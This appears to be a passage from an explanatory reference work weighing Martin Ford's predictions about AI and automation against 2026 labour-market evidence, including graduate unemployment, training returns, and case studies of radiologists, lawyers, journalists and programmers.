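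The standard example was freestyle chess, in which teams may consult chess programs before each move. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament that grandmasters had also entered. According to Ford, a human team with several programs could still beat any single program as of 2014.

Ford doubted that this advantage would last. The teams compared suggestions from different programs and picked the best, much as Watson ranked the answers from its many algorithms, so a program might learn to do the same. He was right that the human advantage was fragile, but no program for combining the others was needed, because ordinary chess programs became so strong that people can rarely improve on their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

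Chess has fixed rules, so it is only a limited guide to office work. Ford also argued that most firms will not pay much extra for excellent performance in routine work, though he offered little evidence beyond suggesting that readers call their cable company. He expected the jobs working alongside software to go to a small elite. The economist Tyler Cowen had estimated that 10 to 15 percent of American workers would be well equipped for them, and Ford thought even this might be too high in the long run, because firms could offshore many of the jobs. The jobs might also be short-lived, because people who work with software that learns, like WorkFusion's freelancers, may be training it to replace them.

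Ford's best evidence came from *Super Crunchers* (2007), in which the Yale professor Ian Ayres described many studies where algorithms outperformed human experts. Experts who saw the algorithm's result before deciding still did worse than the algorithm alone. If that holds widely, giving a person the final decision can make the result worse, and an employer has little reason to pay an expert to work with the algorithm. But it is easiest to show that an algorithm is better when there is a clear right answer, and many professional decisions lack one.

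Ford saw one possible exception in health care, where he imagined a new kind of professional who would work with an AI diagnostic system after far less training than a doctor needs. The shorter training would make it less risky to prepare for a job that may not last.

### When training is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how much the life of a job matters. The numbers are this reference's own and do not come from Ford. Suppose training costs $60,000, including wages lost while studying, and raises pay by $10,000 a year for as long as the new job exists. Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less people value money they must wait a year for, and let h be the chance each year that the job disappears. The extra pay is then worth about

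10,000 / (r + h)

With r at 3 percent and h at 5 percent, the training is worth $125,000, more than twice its cost. If h rises to 20 percent, it is worth only about $43,000, and the student loses money. The student breaks even when h is just under 14 percent, which corresponds to a job that lasts a little over seven years on average. Training can therefore become a bad investment long before a job vanishes, and this is the strongest form of Ford's argument as it applies to one person.

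By the same formula, though, a $20,000 course would pay for itself even if h were 40 percent. Skills that carry over to another job also keep some of their value when the first job goes. And h varies between occupations. Ford considers nurses and electricians hard to replace, so training for those jobs should be a fairly safe investment. The calculation is a reason to doubt long, narrow training for exposed occupations. To reject retraining in general, Ford also needs to show that the safer occupations cannot employ everyone who would retrain for them.

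### What a large trial found

A randomised trial has tested the main federal job programmes in the United States, one for adults in general and one for "dislocated" workers, mostly people who had been laid off. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), the evaluation began in 2008 and measured results 30 months after random assignment. It took place in 28 local areas, and *The Wia Adult and Dislocated Work Programs*, a conference paper on the trial, explains that the researchers chose the areas at random so that the findings would apply to the whole country.

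D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015) report that "intensive services", mainly individual help from staff such as career counselling and skills assessment, raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over 30 months, or 7 to 20 percent, depending on the data source. Adding money for training produced no clear further rise in that time. Thirty months may be too short to judge training, because people earn less while they study. The comparison is also imperfect because some applicants who got no training money from the programmes found courses elsewhere.

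The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, saw the earlier 15-month results as part of "a decades-long trend of ineffective employment and training programs". That is too sweeping, given what help from staff achieved. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) caution that the findings might have been different in a stronger economy or with better funding, but think they probably still apply to the programmes Congress introduced in 2014 to replace the old ones.

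The trial gives Ford some support, since courses are the usual remedy for displaced workers and they showed little benefit. But it took place years before generative AI, so it cannot show how well a displaced accountant would do after retraining as a nurse. A better result would not have refuted Ford either. If counselling helps one person get a job that another applicant would otherwise have got, this counts as a gain in the trial even though total employment has not changed.

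### Graduates in 2026

Ford's forecast for new graduates has largely come true. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026). Early in 2026, their unemployment rate was well above the 4.2 percent rate for all workers, although graduates usually do better than the overall workforce. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz said that it felt like a recession for them (quoted in Entrepreneur, *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*). By the third quarter, the rate had eased to 5.2 percent, but 42.5 percent of recent graduates were working in jobs that do not usually require a degree (FingerLakes1.com, *College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026). Such jobs are not always badly paid, and some graduates use them as a first step.

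A degree still offers some protection. Pender, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Education Pays 2026* that unemployment among people aged 25 to 34 in 2025 was 3.1 percent for graduates and 5.8 percent for those with only a high school diploma. This gap may understate the advantage, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Waldron reports in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* that labour force participation fell by 2.6 percentage points among young non-graduates between 2006 and 2025, but only 0.8 points among young graduates.

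It is much less clear that AI caused the rise in graduate unemployment. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, attribute most of it to remote work. In occupations people can do from home, such as software engineering, unemployment among young graduates rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while the rate for older workers fell slightly. In occupations that require being on site, the unemployment gap between young and older graduates soon returned to normal. A rough calculation suggests that remote work explains 64 percent of the total increase. The researchers think firms avoid hiring beginners they would have to train remotely. At one Fortune 500 company, people who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and the company preferred experienced recruits for teams spread across several locations.

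Jobs that people can do from home are largely what Ford calls software jobs, so automation could in principle produce the same pattern. But the rise began before generative AI spread widely, and Emanuel and colleagues still found the gap between young and old when they held exposure to AI constant. Their 64 percent estimate only runs through 2024, though, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the more capable AI agents that came later.

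The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) blames weak hiring in general. The institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that the monthly US hiring rate has fallen to levels last seen in 2013 and 2014, and that hiring fell across industries, including those that employ few graduates. Few workers are leaving their jobs, so it is hard for newcomers to get in. Employment in the information sector, which many people watch for signs of AI's effects, has fallen by 8.5 percent since 2023, but the sector employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. These findings are good evidence of a general slowdown but weaker evidence against an effect of AI, because accountants and programmers work in every industry and figures for whole industries can hide what happens to them.

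*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) has the most recent data. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of the previous four summers, and also with older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant jump in unemployment, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This makes a sudden collapse in 2026 unlikely, but a gradual decline that began earlier would be harder to detect because it would also affect the comparison years. Fairlie and Wu also mention several studies that found sizeable declines among young workers in the most exposed occupations, which an average for all graduates can easily hide.

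### The pay gap and college enrolment

Graduates still earn much more than other workers. In the second quarter of 2026, the median full-time worker aged 25 or over with at least a bachelor's degree earned $1,768 a week, 78 percent more than the $994 for a high school graduate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment*. Pender and colleagues, who exclude people with advanced degrees, put the gap at 62 percent in 2024. Ford said the gap might survive, so these figures don't contradict him, but they do mean that students still have a strong financial reason to get a degree.

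Enrolment has fallen less than Ford's forecast suggests. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who go to college straight after high school fell from 68 percent in 2014 to 63 percent in 2024. Total enrolment was nearly 20 million in 2024, below the peak of 21 million in 2010 and 2011 but well above the level of the early 2000s. Opinion has changed far more than behaviour, with only 31 percent of Americans now calling a college education "very important", down from 70 percent in 2013. Students from poor areas have not recently turned away from college as Ford feared, either. At high schools with many poor students, 51 percent of graduates went straight to college in both 2024 and 2025.

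Enrolment also tends to rise when jobs are scarce, as it did after 2008, because people who cannot find work go back to school. A weak job market can therefore raise enrolment, at least for a few years, rather than lower it as Ford predicted.

So far students have mostly changed what they study. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent in autumn 2026. At four-year colleges, enrolment fell by 12.4 percent in computer and information science and rose by 6.2 percent in health subjects. This fits Ford's view of which jobs are vulnerable, but the students are responding by choosing a different degree. Enrolment in master's programmes fell by 3.7 percent, and AI is only one possible reason. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse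 Finds* (2026) also points to high costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

### An income that does not depend on a job

Ford still wants people to study. He wrote in 2009 that a turn away from college would waste talent that society might badly need, and that this was probably the best single argument for a new kind of income. People would receive it without having a job, and it would include incentives to behave in useful ways, above all to continue their education. It would also keep people spending if machines took over most paid work. In *Rise of the Robots* he proposed a guaranteed basic income, which he thought would also encourage people to start businesses.

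Ford is as pessimistic as before about the usual remedies. His publisher, Basic Books, says in its description of the June 2026 edition that more training and education "aren't going to work". The evidence on graduates does not yet justify so strong a claim. Ford's incentive to study would matter most if a degree stopped raising pay, but in 2026 a degree still raises pay by more than half.

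## After ChatGPT: Ford's updated position and the record of four professions

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about fourteen months after *Rule of the Robots* appeared. ChatGPT could draft the kinds of reports, summaries and code that Ford had long expected software to take over. In a BBC interview in May 2023, he said that office workers were in more danger than Uber drivers, because AI could already write reports while self-driving cars had not yet arrived. His example of a job that is hard to automate was cleaning hotel rooms, which is similar to his housekeeper example from 2009. His comparison with drivers is much weaker now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

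Ford's list of safer work in that interview was similar to the one in his 2021 book, but he narrowed the creative category to people who come up with new ideas. He thought graphic design and visual art might be among the first jobs to disappear. He still considered nurses, electricians and plumbers relatively safe, and he added investigative journalists, who depend on relationships with people.

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled ChatGPT but needed much less computing power. Ford responded by giving away his 2009 book, *The Lights in the Tunnel*. *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs* argued that powerful AI was bound to become cheap and available everywhere, that companies would inevitably use it to automate jobs, and that the effects might come "much sooner and more suddenly than we expect". Ford also called the book prescient,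 partly because it had predicted that AI would be the next major use for growing computer power.

### The reasoning in the 2026 edition

The new edition of *Rise of the Robots* came out on June 2, 2026. *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an extract published in the magazine In These Times, begins with executives' forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could destroy half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Jim Farley, the head of Ford Motor Company, soon made a similar prediction about half of all white-collar workers in the United States. These forecasts are weak evidence, since Amodei sells the technology and neither man had yet seen losses on that scale.

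Researchers disagree about whether today's methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Ford replies that automation does not require it, because "virtually all jobs are specialized". He made the same point about narrow AI in 2009, but he can now point to products built for one profession on a general language model. He cites Microsoft's claim that its diagnostic system is up to four times as accurate as doctors on especially difficult cases. The doctors in that comparison had to work without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real hospital.

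Ford ties the timing mainly to AI agents. When a chatbot drafts a letter, someone still has to request, check and send it, whereas an agent could in principle handle the whole case. In August 2026 Ford added a condition, that AI will not take most jobs until models can learn on the job. A language model does most of its learning before a company starts using it. It can read instructions and notes about past work, but it does not steadily improve with experience as a new employee does. Ford's 2015 test asked whether someone could learn a job from a detailed record of it. The new condition fills a gap in that test, because much of what an employee learns in the first year is never recorded.

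Ford also argues that AI companies need to replace workers to make money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025, and American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. If AI companies could charge customers half of every salary saved, they would take in $410 billion a year by replacing workers who earn about 4.6 percent of that total (this reference's arithmetic). Those job losses would be large but far from total. The companies could also earn the money by selling tools that make employees more productive, so the need for a return is not evidence of which kind of product will succeed.

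This argument is also hard to reconcile with Ford's reaction to DeepSeek. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, competition will pass most of the savings to customers, and the companies that paid for the data centres may never recover their money. The DeepSeek argument is the stronger of the two, because cheap AI makes automation more attractive to employers even if the investors lose money.

Ford no longer treats manual work as much of a refuge. Amazon has more than a million robots in its distribution centres, and some can pick varied items from shelves, a task that until recently required a person. He expects robots to spread first through warehouses and factories, then into fast-food restaurants and supermarkets. The publisher's description of Ford's new edition still suggests that office work will be automated first. It says lawyers, financial analysts and software developers are "poised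 to be replaced", while robots "increasingly threaten" manual jobs.

### Radiologists

Radiologists have become scarcer and better paid since Ford chose them as his main example. According to Deena Mousa's September 2025 article in the magazine Works in Progress, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, an increase greater than inflation.

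A lack of software does not explain this. By the summer of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of the medical AI devices on its list. Some clearly save work. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, and most low-risk scans went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. But American clinics generally use only one reader already. To save as much work, they would have to let software read some scans alone, which raises the liability problem Ford identified in 2009.

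The Royal College of Radiologists reported that demand for CT and MRI scans in the United Kingdom rose by about 8 percent in 2024, while the number of radiologists rose by less than 5 percent. If demand kept growing at that rate, software would have to cut radiologists' time per scan by more than 7 percent every year to keep the need for radiologists from growing.

Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on other work, such as advising doctors, supervising scans and teaching. This supports Autor's view of jobs as bundles of tasks. But if software did all the reading and nothing else changed, demand would have to rise by 56 percent to keep every radiologist employed. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, an American research body, expects imaging use to grow by only 17 to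 27 percent between 2023 and 2055. With that growth, hospitals would need roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer radiologists than in 2023. Ford was wrong about the early stage of automation in radiology, but he could still be right about a later one.

### Lawyers

New lawyers have also done well. The National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4 percent of American law graduates from the class of 2024 had jobs about ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded. But large firms often choose recruits up to two years before they start work, so new technology is slow to affect these figures.

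AI now does much more than the document searches Ford described in 2015. Law firms use it to research cases, review contracts and write first drafts. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested two AI tools with 127 law students. The tools raised productivity, measured as quality per minute, by 34 to 140 percent on most of the six tasks. If firms had a fixed amount of drafting to do, gains of this size would reduce the need for junior lawyers.

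One reason they have not clearly done so is that somebody has to be responsible for the work. In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Better software will make such errors rarer, but courts will still hold the lawyer responsible. Clients also pay for advice from someone they trust. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists lawyers among the jobs that people can do remotely but that have relatively low exposure to AI, because the work requires human interaction. Ford's publisher, by contrast, names lawyers first among the workers AI is about to replace.

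The staff who support lawyers look more vulnerable than the lawyers, as both Ford and Autor expected. Government forecasters expect American employment of lawyers to grow by 4 percent between 2024 and 2034, but they expect almost no growth for paralegals. In November 2025 the law firm Clifford Chance said it would cut about a tenth of its business-services staff in London, partly because of AI.

### Journalists and Hammond's forecast

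Kristian Hammond predicted that algorithms would write more than 90 percent of news articles within fifteen years, a period that ends in 2026. For newspapers, the prediction has almost certainly failed. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran AI-detection software on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9 percent of them. That share would have had to rise tenfold in about a year for Hammond to be right.

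The forecast is closer to correct if it covers everything that looks like an article. Graphite, a marketing firm, examined 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that by late 2024 AI was producing about half of new articles. Many of the AI-written ones were product guides and similar pages that few people read. The estimate also relied on detection software, which sometimes labels human writing as AI-written and misses text that AI wrote.

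Hammond told the journalist Steven Levy that computers would mostly write stories nobody was covering, such as accounts of minor sports matches. He expected the total number of articles to grow and reporters to keep working, and never meant that 90 percent of journalists would lose their jobs. Ford used the forecast as a warning about white-collar jobs, but even if it had come true, it would have been a poor measure of how many journalists newspapers employ.

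Newspapers cut many journalists' jobs, but mostly before generative AI. The Pew Research Center found that American newspaper newsrooms lost 57 percent of their jobs between 2008 and 2020, as advertising moved to the internet. AI now threatens journalists in a way that Ford's mechanism does not describe, because they can lose their jobs even if no machine can do them. When a search engine answers a question with an AI summary, fewer readers visit the newspaper that did the reporting. Pew found that in March 2025 people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of searches that produced a summary, compared with 15 percent of those that did not. Two months later Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff, and its chief executive pointed to its dependence on unpredictable web traffic.

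### Programmers

AI has advanced furthest in programming, where agents can write code, run it and correct their own errors. They can now often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Even the much simpler tools of 2023 saved time. Stevenson (2024), in *AI Will Cause Jobs to Evolve*, cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in an average of 71 minutes, compared with 161 minutes for those without one. If every task in the job sped up this much, demand for software would have to rise by 126 percent to keep all programmers employed. But programmers also decide what to build and check that it works, so AI saves them a smaller share of their time across the whole job.

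The losses so far are concentrated among beginners. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. Base pay rose somewhat faster for the youngest group than for older developers in the years after ChatGPT. This is compatible with weaker demand for young developers, because their average pay would rise if firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid beginners.

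Besides AI, three other changes could have hurt young programmers. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change that year stopped American companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. It therefore matters whether beginners in other occupations exposed to AI had the same trouble.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

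The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations with a score that other researchers had built from ratings of individual tasks:

β = E₁ + ½E₂

Here E₁ is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could speed up by at least half, and E₂ is the share that would also need additional software.

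Brynjolfsson and colleagues then divided the occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to growth in the less exposed jobs, the shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. It had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and removing all computer occupations made almost no difference to the result for the young.

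The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use the AI model Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because interest rates or a general slump would not obviously produce the same pattern.

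Interest rates explain little of the gap. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argued this in February, and in the August version, adjusting for interest rates barely changes the result. In that comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduces this to 15 points. But Lambert and Schindler (2026), who used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payroll records, found that adjusting for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and employment.

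Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate changes more when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. It shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only marginally significant. Something else may have been hurting graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be particularly good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Ford would presumably choose the second explanation, but the data are not enough to tell which is right.

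The size of the national gap is also uncertain. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 percentage points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records over a similar period. ADP's sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. For these reasons, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, describe their results as patterns, not as proof that AI caused them.

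The study also complicates Ford's answer to Polanyi. Growth was weaker among beginners in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and stronger among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Machine learning needs examples, and much of what people learn from colleagues and difficult clients leaves no record to train on. If models start to learn on the job, as Ford thinks they must, experienced workers would lose some of this protection.

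### Why broader studies found little disruption

In October 2025 researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, two American policy research centres, found no broad disruption from AI. They measured how far the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. A standard index for this is

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ,ₜ − sᵢ,₀|

where sᵢ,₀ is occupation i's share of all workers at the start and sᵢ,ₜ its share later. If 2 percent of workers moved from clerical jobs to nursing and nothing else changed, D would be 2 percent. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT existed.

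These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6 percent for all workers in the sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall there removes at most

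0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6 percent

of total employment. An index of occupations can also miss a change in who does the work. If a firm hires an experienced accountant instead of a beginner, the number of accountants stays the same.

Layoff counts also miss people whom AI kept from being hired. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Someone who was never hired has no lost job to report and usually cannot know whether AI was the reason.

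Unemployment figures should include some of these people, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work was more common. A graduate who cannot find an office job may take a job in a shop and count as employed, so fewer openings in exposed occupations need not raise unemployment much. That would still be a loss for the graduate, and it is close to what Ford predicted in 2009.

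### Stevenson's more hopeful view

Betsey Stevenson, a University of Michigan economist who advised President Obama, discussed these questions with Ford in October 2025 on *How AI Will Impact the Future of Work* (2025), an episode of On with Kara Swisher. In a seminar the year before, she called AI a tool like the steam engine or electricity, except that it replaces intellectual rather than physical strength, according to *AI Will Cause Jobs to Evolve* (2024), from her university's Ford School of Public Policy. In her optimistic scenario, AI frees people from some of their work, much as farm machinery freed most people from growing food.

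Ford agrees about the past but doubts that the comparison still holds. People who left farming could move into work that required thinking, and he asks where workers would go once machines can do that too. Stevenson cites an experiment in which ChatGPT helped university-educated workers finish simple writing tasks in 40 percent less time, with 18 percent higher quality scores. This fits her view of AI as a tool that makes workers more productive. But an employer could also use the time saved to employ fewer of them, and would need 67 percent more writing to keep them all busy.

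Stevenson does not assume that everyone will gain. In Pushkin's *Finding Meaning (and Money) in the AI Age*, a podcast interview, she asks how to share the benefits of AI widely, and recalls that household appliances gave many American women more free time but also a crisis of meaning. She and Ford both worry about who gets the money. They differ more over whether paid work will remain the main way to distribute it.
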